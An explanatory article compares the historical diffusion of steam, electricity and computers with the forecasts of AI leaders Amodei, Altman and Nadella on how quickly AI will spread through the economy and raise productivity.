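# What AI company leaders say about how fast AI will spread through the economy, compared with past technologies

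## What diffusion means, and how long it took for steam, electricity and computers

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across an economy, from first availability to wide and intensive use. Leaders of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, say that AI will diffuse much faster than earlier technologies. Many economists expect a pace closer to that of the past. For example, *Artificial intelligence and employment*, a Canadian essay from the Future Skills Centre, concludes that adoption rates for AI will probably not differ much from the broad historical pattern.

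The precedents in this debate are mostly general-purpose technologies, which most industries use, which keep improving and which prompt further inventions. Steam, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and according to an IMF article (2025), AI is probably one too. But nobody can infer how fast a technology will spread from the label alone. Economists have applied it so freely, including to lasers and the factory system, that David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worried that the concept was getting out of hand.

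### The stages of diffusion

A technology goes through several stages, which can be years apart, before it changes an economy. First, it goes on sale. People and firms start to use it, which economists call adoption. They come to rely on it for a large share of their work, and then they reorganise the work around it. Finally, labour productivity (output per hour worked) rises enough to show up in national statistics.

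Suppose a software company puts an AI assistant on sale in January, and in March an insurer buys a licence for each of its 1,000 claims handlers. A survey would now count the insurer as an early adopter. By December, most handlers use the assistant only to tidy up emails, which now takes them ten minutes a day instead of twenty and so saves about 2% of an eight-hour day. Each claim still passes through the same four desks and needs the same signatures, so although the insurer adopted the assistant early, it settles barely more claims per hour than before.

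Anyone who hears a claim about the speed of AI can therefore ask three things:

- Which stage is the speaker timing? The insurer needed two months to buy the assistant and may need ten years to redesign how it handles claims.

- When does the clock start? It could start with the models on sale today or with a future, stronger AI. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, observes that general-purpose technologies typically transform societies very gradually, but argues that an AI able to replace human labour in most domains would be closer to the Neolithic Revolution or the Industrial Revolution. A person who has that AI in mind is not really contradicting a person who has a chatbot in mind.

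- What does the speaker measure? A count of users includes people who open a product once a week. Revenue is what customers pay the seller, and they may pay well before they get much out of the product. Productivity is output per hour. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, also moves with the number of hours people work.

### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. By 1830 steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power in Britain, and even in 1870 mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated the effect of this slow spread on productivity in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). He found that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity in 1760–1800 and 0.02 points in 1800–30. This rose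 to 0.20 points in 1830–50 and peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70, then fell to 0.21.

Crafts used growth accounting, a method that divides growth among its sources. The contribution of extra steam engines is roughly their share of national income multiplied by the growth of steam power per worker. Their early contribution was small because their share of income was small. For stationary engines, power per worker grew by 3.9% a year in both 1800–30 and 1870–1910. The engines' share of national income was 0.4% in the earlier period and 2.2% in the later one, so their contribution to annual growth rose from about 0.02 percentage points to 0.09.

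Engines stayed scarce because they were expensive to run. A horsepower of steam cost a typical Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870. High-pressure engines burned far less coal, but they were not economical in textile mills until engineers invented a better boiler in the early 1840s. About two thirds of steam's peak contribution came from railways, which barely existed before 1830.

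The 2003 working paper puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's main effect at about 80 years. The published article, Crafts (2004), places the peak about a hundred years after Watt. The two figures match the start and end of the 1850–70 peak. The estimates leave out gains that steam made possible elsewhere, such as larger factories clustered in bigger towns. Crafts thought these gains mattered mostly after 1850, so counting them would strengthen the case for a late peak.

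### Electricity in American factories

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made electricity the standard comparison for computers with a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Its best-known figures, given in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, are for about 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb. Electric motors then supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, and 3% of homes had electric light. David and Wright report that the motors' share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Devine (1983) counts 45 years from the first electric motor in a factory to the 1929 figure.

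Productivity growth lagged behind the spread of electric motors. Total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity already supplied half of factories' power before most of that gain came.

The reason lies in how factories first used electricity. A steam-powered factory had one big engine turning long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors at first often just added them to this equipment, in an arrangement called group drive, where each motor turned a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. The building and the order of the work stayed the same. Under unit drive, which spread in the 1920s, every machine had its own motor, so factories no longer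 needed the shafts and belts or the heavy walls that had held them up. Firms could build on a single storey, place machines in the order materials passed through them, and shut down one section for changes without stopping the whole plant. But this required a new factory, and it made no sense to scrap an old one that still worked. In addition, electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914–17.

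Electricity was only part of the reason productivity surged in the 1920s. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial labour was 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to two largely independent changes that coincided, one in power technology and one in the labour market. They have good evidence that electricity mattered. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that had electrified most, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests some common cause. Still, a forecaster who applies electricity's 40-year lag to AI is also assuming labour-market conditions like those of the 1920s.

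### Computers and the Solow paradox

In a 1987 book review, *We'd better watch out*, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, Triplett (1999) discussed several possible explanations, including that computers were not really everywhere, because they made up only a small share of the capital stock. About one in four American workers used a computer in mid-1987, according to The New York Review of Books, and about one in two did by the late 1990s.

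Labour productivity in American business outside farming then began to grow faster, rising by 1.36% a year in 1974–90, 1.54% in 1991–95 and 2.43% in 1996–2001, according to estimates by the economists Oliner and Sichel, which Crafts set beside his own for steam. Information and communications technology accounted for 0.87 percentage points of growth in the early 1990s and 1.79 points after 1995, enough to explain the whole acceleration. However, 0.77 of the 1.79 points came from efficiency gains in the industries that made the equipment, not from offices that had learned to use computers.

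*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) places Solow's remark roughly two decades into the computer era, which would put the acceleration a little under three decades in. Crafts thought this was quick. Even in 1974–90, the years Solow was complaining about, computing and communications added 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, well above steam's peak contribution of 0.38. He suggested that the true paradox was perhaps that people had expected so much.

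### The productivity J-curve

New technologies of this kind require many other changes before they bring economic gains. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, lists new plant, skills, forms of organisation and regulation, and says that putting them in place typically takes "decades, rather than years". Economists call a firm's own spending on such changes complementary investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson added that this spending makes productivity look worse than it is at first, and better than it is later.

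The distortion comes from how statisticians calculate TFP growth:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose the insurer takes 100 of its 1,000 handlers off claims for a year to redesign the process and train their colleagues. It settles 10% fewer claims with the same number of paid hours, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, from 100 to 90. That figure is too low, because the statistics do not count the better process those 100 people are developing as output. The next year they go back to claims, and the new process lets the firm settle 20% more than it did at the start. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120. This overstates the gain in efficiency, because the new process is a kind of capital that does not appear among the inputs, so everything it yields is counted as efficiency.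 On a graph, the error dips below zero and then climbs above it, like a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the size of this hidden capital. If investors value a firm at far more than its buildings and machines would cost to replace, the excess may be the value of its training, software and reorganised work. In the 2021 version of their paper, they estimated that American TFP was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, after adjusting for the intangible investments that go with computer hardware and software. The method relies on investors pricing firms correctly, so in a stock-market bubble it would count some of the overvaluation as capital.

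Because of the J-curve, poor early productivity figures are not enough reason to write off a technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in a separate chapter on AI that optimism about a technology and disappointment with the statistics can both be justified. But a technology that never amounts to much will also produce poor early figures, so flat productivity cannot show whether gains will come later. Evidence that firms are retraining people and rebuilding their work around the technology would be more useful.

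### Newer technologies arrive sooner

The lags get shorter across these three cases, but three is a small sample. The largest body of evidence on whether this is a general trend concerns the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and reports an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. In a 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn estimated that the lag fell by 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. Half the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but less than 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. The trend was about as steep before 1950 as after, so digital technology did not start it. If AI reaches most countries faster than any earlier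 technology, that will be roughly in line with the two-century trend.

The 45-year figure is also an average across rich and poor countries. The United States and Britain adopted new technologies much sooner than the others, so the average is not a reliable guide to how long an American firm will take to adopt one.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag came out at 41 years, with large differences between technologies:

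| Technology | Year the count starts | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the pattern. Solar took longer to reach the average country than electricity did, and electric cars took more than twice as long as personal computers, which have the same starting year. This is probably partly because a country has to build or import panels, vehicles and chargers. The choice of starting point also explains part of the difference. The count begins with the first silicon cell at Bell Labs for solar and a General Motors prototype for electric cars, but for 4G it begins with the commercial launch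 in Norway, which came after years of development.

Countries that have adopted a technology also differ in how heavily they use it. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively, on average, as advanced economies did. Mobile networks were the striking exception. Developing economies scored 35% higher than advanced ones on 4G, but the data count everyone who lives within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it.

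## Amodei: much faster than past technologies, but not infinitely fast

Amodei expects AI to transform the economy within years rather than decades, but not immediately. He explained why in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He returned to this reasoning in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about AI's risks, and in *"We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

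### Powerful AI and what would hold it back

The forecasts in the 2024 essay cover the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI. Such a model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and writing. It could do anything a person can do at a computer, work alone on a task for days or weeks, and direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or in teams. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. In February 2026 he told Patel that it clearly did not exist yet, so the modest economic effects of earlier models do not count against his forecast.

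Amodei argues that building hardware and running experiments would still take time, however clever such an AI is. He therefore disagrees with people who expect it to transform the world within days, as each improvement helps it make the next. He can also think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would speed up progress, so he disagrees with those who expect superhuman intelligence to add very little. But he takes seriously their concern that a lack of data and social obstacles hold progress back.

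To find a position between these extremes, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot, and in the same way extra intelligence helps little when something else is scarce. He calls the extra progress that it brings the marginal returns to intelligence, and lists five things that can keep them low:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so experiments on them take a certain amount of time.

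- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few results from particle accelerators to choose between them.

- Intrinsic complexity. When three stars pull on one another, tiny errors in measuring their positions grow exponentially. Even a vast increase in computing power would extend a forecast of their paths only slightly.

- Constraints from humans. Nuclear power works well technically, but Amodei thinks that regulation and misplaced fears have held it back.

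- Physical laws. A chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend eight of those years on thinking and paperwork, and two waiting for cells and animals to grow. If AI does the thinking and paperwork 100 times faster, the project still takes just over two years. Amodei argues that intelligence would then start to shorten the wait too, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. If it cut the wait to six months, the whole project would take about seven months. He says intelligence "routes around" the other factors, although it can never get round physical laws. He gives no general estimate of how long this would take, and much of his disagreement with more cautious forecasters depends on that timing.

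In a footnote, Amodei names research on general-purpose technologies and the intangible investments that accompany them as the closest economics work he knows of. The same research produced the J-curve, which helps explain why earlier technologies took so long to show up in productivity figures. On his argument, AI would differ from those technologies by helping to remove the obstacles to its own use.

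### A century of biology in five to ten years

Amodei's most detailed estimate is for biology. He thinks scientists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. That would fit 50 to 100 years' worth of discoveries into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

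Amodei bases the factor of ten on evidence that a shortage of talented researchers seems to limit the rate of discovery. The same few researchers often make several of the discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a natural part of the immune system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. And because most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers could pursue many at once. He also does not expect clinical trials to invalidate the estimate, since drugs that work very well need less testing. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, for example.

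Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, yet he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. These views are consistent because running more projects at once doesn't make each one faster. If a discovery takes four successive rounds of experiments and each round lasts six months, it will take at least two years, however many AI scientists there are. But if a million AI scientists each start a different project on the same day, a great many discoveries could arrive together two years later.

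The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says. The step from discoveries to overall progress is also shaky. If the major discoveries drive half of progress and only that half speeds up tenfold, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would produce 55 years of progress. Amodei gets 100 years by assuming that nearly everything else follows from the major discoveries. Medicine is also an unusually easy case for diffusion. As he points out, people generally use a drug once it exists, which is not true of many other technologies.

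### The "dream scenario" for poor countries

Amodei is less confident in AI's ability to speed up economic growth than in its ability to invent things, because human constraints and complexity limit an economy more than a laboratory. The 2024 essay's main growth figure is 20% a year for poor countries, a "dream scenario" that he says will not happen by default. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technologies. By comparison, several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century.

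He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in 5 to 10 years. He puts the African figure at about $2,000, and China's was roughly $13,000 in 2024. Starting from $2,000, growth of 20% a year gives:

| | GDP per head after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Population stays the same | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| Population grows 2.5% a year | $4,400 | $9,700 |

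So the claim roughly holds over ten years, if the 20% is growth per person, but not over five. Catching up with China in five years would take growth of about 45% a year. Amodei adds that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States, which he puts at about $75,000 a head. After ten years at 20%, only countries that started above about $12,000 a head would have passed that level, and $12,000 is close to China's level now.

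Patel also argued that the poor countries that caught up did so by combining foreign capital and know-how with underused workers, and that cheap labour stops being an advantage if AI does the work. Amodei suggested building data centres in Africa and starting AI-driven drug companies in developing countries. These proposals give little reason to expect 20% growth.

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei restates his earlier growth figure more loosely. He writes that he had suggested sustained growth of 10–20% a year might be possible, and he no longer limits this to poor countries or calls it a dream.

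### From powerful AI to trillions in revenue

In the interview, Amodei described two exponential curves, one for what AI models can do and another for their spread through the economy, which is also fast but comes later. His hunch was that powerful AI would arrive within one to three years. He was less sure how long it would then take to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue. He told Patel it could take one or two years, possibly as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long. He found it hard to imagine that the trillions would not arrive before 2030.

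Revenue on that scale would mean AI was doing a great deal of work. Amodei values the world's labour at $60 trillion a year, and calculates that a company could earn $3 trillion by doing a quarter of it at a fifth of the human price. If that happened within five years of powerful AI arriving, AI would have spread far faster than steam, electricity or computers ever did.

Amodei's reasons for expecting a delay come largely from selling to big companies. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is easy to install, but a large company's legal, security and compliance teams have to approve it. Executives have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, then explain it to the managers below them, who plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Someone also has to change the security permissions and rewrite old software. As a result, start-ups adopt a new product many months before a large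 food company does. Nearly all these delays come from buying a tool and setting it up. He says much less about the need to redesign work around the tool, which slowed the adoption of electricity for decades and which Satya Nadella of Microsoft emphasises.

The uncertainty matters to Anthropic because it has to reserve data centres one or two years before it needs them. At the start of 2026 its revenue was about $10 billion a year. If that grew tenfold in each of the next two years, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But if Amodei ordered enough computing power for that and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to only $250 billion. He therefore buys less computing power than Anthropic would need if revenue grew as fast as he thinks it might.

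Patel thought this caution was hard to reconcile with a forecast of powerful AI in one to three years. Amodei's answer is reasonable, since a two-year delay could ruin a company that had already ordered the computers, even if it made little difference historically. Fortune contrasted Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American infrastructure with Amazon's plan to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone. By November, Anthropic had committed to spending $895.4 billion, of which $70 billion was due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is about a year's revenue at the company's latest quarterly rate.

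### Is slow diffusion just an excuse?

Patel suspects that people blame slow diffusion when the real problem is that the models cannot do the work. Patel (2025) argued in June that the largest American companies hold back on AI because it is hard to get humanlike work out of it, not because their managers are stodgy. That December, in *Thoughts on AI progress*, he called the diffusion-lag explanation "cope for missing capabilities" ("cope" is slang for a comforting excuse).

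He made the argument to Amodei by comparing AI with new employees. Companies hire people all the time, even though each one might turn out to be a bad hire and needs months to learn the job. An AI could read all of a company's files and messages in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. A company that liked one copy could add a thousand more without risking a bad hire. If AI could do the job, he argued, it should be easier to bring in than a person.

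Amodei replied that companies are slow to adopt AI even when it is capable enough. A developer at a large company can start using Claude Code as easily as one at a start-up, but usually does so months later. Both use the same model, so its shortcomings cannot explain the delay.

That example is convincing, but it accounts for months of delay rather than years. Patel's explanation looks stronger for office work outside programming. Amodei partly conceded the point when he said deployment was being blocked because models were not yet reliable enough at using a computer. He also said many large companies were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process for Claude Code, and moving much faster than they had for Anthropic's more basic service. This fits Patel's explanation, since a better product shortened the delay.

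The comparison with hiring is imperfect because a new employee usually steps into an existing job, with a manager, a contract and access rights, while a company has to work these out afresh for an AI. The AI can read the company's files in minutes only after someone decides that it may see them. Future data could help show whether ability or organisation is the main obstacle. If it is ability, a better model should raise use at many companies within months. If it is organisation, companies should keep finding new uses for the same model for years.

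### Why Amodei expects AI to differ from earlier technologies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives four reasons to expect AI to disrupt work more than earlier technologies did. First, it improves faster. In two years, models went from barely completing a line of code to writing almost all the code for some engineers. Second, it covers more kinds of mental work, so a junior employee who loses a job in finance may find that AI has also taken similar jobs in law and consulting. Third, it is advancing from the bottom of the range of human ability, which threatens less able workers in every occupation, and retraining may not help them. Fourth, its developers quickly fill the gaps in what it can do. If a machine makes widgets but someone still has to load it, that person keeps a job and becomes far more productive. But AI developers can collect examples of whatever a model does badly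 and train the next one on them, often within months.

Most of these points concern how hard workers would find the change, not how soon it would come, but the ability to fill gaps is directly relevant to how fast AI spreads. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to suit the electric motor. AI developers can adapt a model to a company, which could reduce the complementary investment the company needs, though not eliminate it. For example, an insurer would still have to decide who may approve a claim, because training the model can't settle that.

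Amodei accepts that adoption will take years in some places, and says his forecasts allow for this. He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, but estimated that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. He thinks slow diffusion will only delay AI's effects, because he expects start-ups either to help older companies install AI or to take their customers. The history of electricity partly supports this, because the largest gains came from new factories rather than refitted old ones. But replacing the old factories took decades, and a start-up insurer, for example, would need capital, a licence and customers who trusted it.

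Some sceptics agree with Amodei that AI will spread faster than past technologies. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* warns that new technologies usually take longer to spread than even sophisticated observers expect, but still predicts that AI will spread faster than electricity, which took forty years.

### Anthropic's revenue as evidence

Amodei also writes that companies are adopting AI much faster than any previous technology. The main figures he gave Patel to support this were for Anthropic's own revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

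Anthropic's revenue growth did slow, but it sped up first. The company took in $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to GDN Online's *Anthropic revenue surges 14 fold in Q2*. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan's (2026) Fortune report on the company's securities filing, gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter and $17 billion for the third. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, so annual growth was still ahead of the tenfold trend, but quarterly growth had dropped from 144% to 47%. Four quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by 4.7, less than half the tenfold trend, while four at 144% would multiply it by about 35. Because quarterly growth varies so much, a single quarter is a poor basis for predicting the next year.

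Even steady tenfold growth at one company would be weak evidence about a whole economy. In the quarter when Anthropic's revenue more than doubled, OpenAI's rose by only about 18%, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Judging by OpenAI's sales, diffusion would look much slower. The amounts are also still small. At $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic's annual revenue would be about 0.1% of the $60 trillion at which Amodei values the world's labour.

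MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for tokens, the small pieces of data that a model processes. Revenue is therefore a better sign of heavy use than a count of subscribers. But a customer pays the same for tokens whether they produce useful code or nothing of value.

Amodei stands to gain if investors believe AI will spread quickly, especially since Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In 2024 he explained that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because he thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what one has a stake in. Some of his statements do not serve his financial interest. He told Patel that revenue might lag years behind the technology, and in January 2026 he wrote that productivity gains from AI did not yet account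 for a substantial part of American growth. He thought spending on data centres did contribute substantially, because investors were betting on future growth.

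## Altman on falling costs, and Nadella on economic growth as the test

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expects AI to spread because it keeps getting cheaper. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, focuses more on what customers do with AI, and proposes judging it by whether economies start to grow much faster.

### "A few thousand days", then a couple of decades

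In *The Intelligence Age* (2024), an essay published that September, Altman forecasts both when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might arrive and what people will get out of AI in general. He writes that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Counting from publication, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. He also predicts that in the next couple of decades, or by about 2044, people will be able to do things that would have seemed like magic to their grandparents. He does not say how long superintelligence itself would take to spread.

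Altman does say that a shortage of computing power, and of the energy to run it, could hold AI back. Without enough of both, he warned, AI would be scarce and mostly a tool for the rich. In March 2026 he said that if OpenAI can't build enough capacity to meet demand, it either "can't sell it or the price gets really high", as Moneywise quotes him. Electrical equipment is a large part of the problem. High-voltage transformers took 7 to 14 months to arrive before 2020, and the largest now take up to four years. Altman has a stake in this argument, since OpenAI has committed roughly $600 billion to computing power through 2030 and needs investors and governments to support the construction.

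### Ten times cheaper every year

Altman set out his economic reasoning in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. The first observation is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up costs several times as much as the last. If one step costs $1 billion and the next $10 billion, the one after that will cost $100 billion. Nobody would keep paying for long unless the value of each step rose about as quickly. Altman's third observation is that value does rise this quickly, because steady gains in intelligence bring "super-exponential" gains in value to society. He gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's point that extra intelligence achieves little when something else is scarce.

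Altman's second observation, the one about diffusion, is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He compares this with Moore's law, which he describes as a doubling every 18 months. At those rates, after three years the cost of computing would fall to a quarter of its starting level, and the cost of AI to a thousandth.

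Altman's example is a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's list prices fell much less, from $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch to $5 for GPT-4o. The 150-fold figure is a better fit for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model priced at 15 cents. The fall is very fast on any reasonable comparison, but its speed depends a lot on which models one treats as equally good.

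Altman suggests that AI may be like the transistor, a scientific discovery that scaled well and spread into almost every part of the economy. He notes that people rarely think about transistor companies and that the gains are widely shared. His comparison is about how far AI will reach and who will benefit. The transistor would be a discouraging precedent for speed, because Bell Labs built the first one in 1947 and computers did not visibly lift American productivity growth until the mid-1990s. In the same essay, Altman writes that the world never changes all at once and that people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. But he also thinks that anyone in 2035 should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025.

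In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, Altman expects that as the building of data centres becomes automated, the cost of intelligence will fall to little more than that of the electricity it uses. He says an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough electricity for almost 20,000 queries.

The essay also describes several self-reinforcing processes that would speed up the invention and supply of AI. AI helps researchers build better AI, its economic value pays for more data centres, and robots may eventually build more robots. Altman's only comment on how quickly people would change their habits is that, "if history is any guide", they will assimilate new tools quickly. He cites how jobs changed after the Industrial Revolution, which is an odd example because steam had its main effect on British productivity some 80 years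 after Watt's engine.

### Costs that do not fall with the price of AI

Cheaper AI spreads faster if price is what holds customers back. Nadella has seen this happen with cloud computing. Microsoft sold few servers in India when customers had to buy whole machines, but found a far larger market there once customers could rent a fraction of one. He thinks very cheap AI for healthcare could have a similar effect in developing countries.

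The AI itself may be a small part of what a large company spends on an AI project. Suppose an insurer's project costs $10 million a year, with $1 million going to tokens and $9 million to training staff, connecting old software, security checks and people who review the AI's output. If token prices fall by 90%, the project still costs $9.1 million, a saving of 9%. Even free tokens would save only 10%, unless better AI also took over some of the other work.

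PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible* reports Altman's view that companies lag behind what AI can do more because of unresolved questions about governance, security and access to data than because of the technology. Cheaper tokens don't resolve these questions.

Heavy use can make AI expensive for a company even while the price of a given level of AI is falling. *Microsoft's Nadella Questions AI Race* (Das, 2026) reports that Uber used up its whole AI budget for 2026 after urging its engineers to adopt the technology faster. Adoption of Claude Code at the company rose from 32% to 84% in a month, and the cost forced an emergency slowdown. The rise in adoption is good evidence that programmers will take up a useful tool very quickly.

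### "Too ambitious on timelines"

Altman said repeatedly during 2026 that AI was spreading more slowly than he had expected. By early March he had complained at an industry conference that AI's "diffusion, the absorption" was meeting more resistance than he had foreseen. "Looking at what's possible, it does feel sort of surprisingly slow," he said, in remarks Fortune (2026) quotes from The New York Times.

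In May Altman said that economic adoption was "still very early", according to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), an account of his conversation with the Australian bank's head. He thought OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. For example, AI had done much less damage to entry-level office jobs than he had predicted. Adoption was faster in programming, and he called the uptake of AI coding tools one of the fastest he had seen among large companies. He thought companies needed a little longer to turn AI into measurable gains, but said he would be more concerned if people were still asking about productivity a year later.

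He went further on David Senra's podcast in August. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* quotes him saying that he had been wrong about how much inertia the economy has, and that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". People keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but it did not come. He compared this to the years when people still went to Blockbuster's video shops although Netflix would post them a DVD. Altman still does his own email, though he believes AI now offers him a better way to work.

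He also gave a second explanation, that the industry has not yet built the right product. He owned a Palm Treo, an early smartphone, in about 2003, when most of the technology for the iPhone already existed and only the idea for the product was missing. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. A company could fix a bad product within a year or two, and use might then jump, as it did with smartphones. A better product would help less if habits and existing suppliers are the main obstacle. Altman revised his view of how fast people change what they do, but he did not withdraw his forecasts about the technology. He did not offer new dates or say which of his old forecasts he had given up, so it is hard to tell how far his view has moved.

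### Nadella's test

Nadella proposed his test in Patel's *Satya Nadella*, an interview from February 2025. Microsoft was earning $13 billion a year from AI, and Patel asked what would happen if that grew tenfold in four years. Nadella answered that the first thing to look for was GDP growth. He argued that if people say AI is like the Industrial Revolution, the economy should grow as it did then. For him that means the world economy growing at 10% a year, with rich countries growing at 5% after inflation.

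| Growth per year | Years for the economy to double | Size after 20 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.5 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 7 | 6.7 |

His reason is that the gains have to show up among the companies that use AI. Spending on data centres and chips shows only that technology companies believe in AI. "It can't just be supply-side," he said. If AI is as useful as its makers claim, other industries should become more productive and the economy should grow faster. He dismissed a company declaring that it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI at human level in many fields) as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Microsoft had a stake in that question. Its contract with OpenAI at the time let OpenAI's board decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI.

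Patel pointed out that 10% growth in a world economy of about $100 trillion would be worth an extra $10 trillion a year, and asked why Microsoft was investing only $80 billion, not $800 billion, if Nadella believed such growth was possible. Nadella replied that supply and demand have to match at some point, so he watches how much customers pay to use AI models before he builds more. He expected other companies to build too much, and looked forward to renting their spare capacity in 2027 and 2028 as prices fell. Altman, by contrast, worries that there will be too little capacity. Nadella's reply makes sense for a company that has to earn a return on each data centre, but it suggests that he was not counting on 10% growth any time soon.

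### Spreadsheets, lean manufacturing and the law

Nadella thinks the main obstacle is that companies have to change how they work. He described how a multinational prepared a sales forecast before it had personal computers. Offices faxed one another, somebody summarised the faxes in a memo, people added their numbers, and the forecast arrived perhaps just in time for the next quarter. Once the company had computers, somebody emailed a spreadsheet for everyone to edit. The computer mattered because it let the company drop the old procedure. A firm that had used it to type the same memos faster would have gained very little, much like the factory owners who attached electric motors to their old shafts.

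He also compares AI to lean manufacturing, a method of examining a whole production process and continually removing waste from it. He expects managers to do the same for office work, in sales, finance and supply chains, and says that this will take time. Toyota developed its version of lean manufacturing over the decades after the Second World War, and the term "lean production" dates only from 1988. An insurer doing this would trace a claim through all four of its desks, ask what each one adds, and then decide where to use AI.

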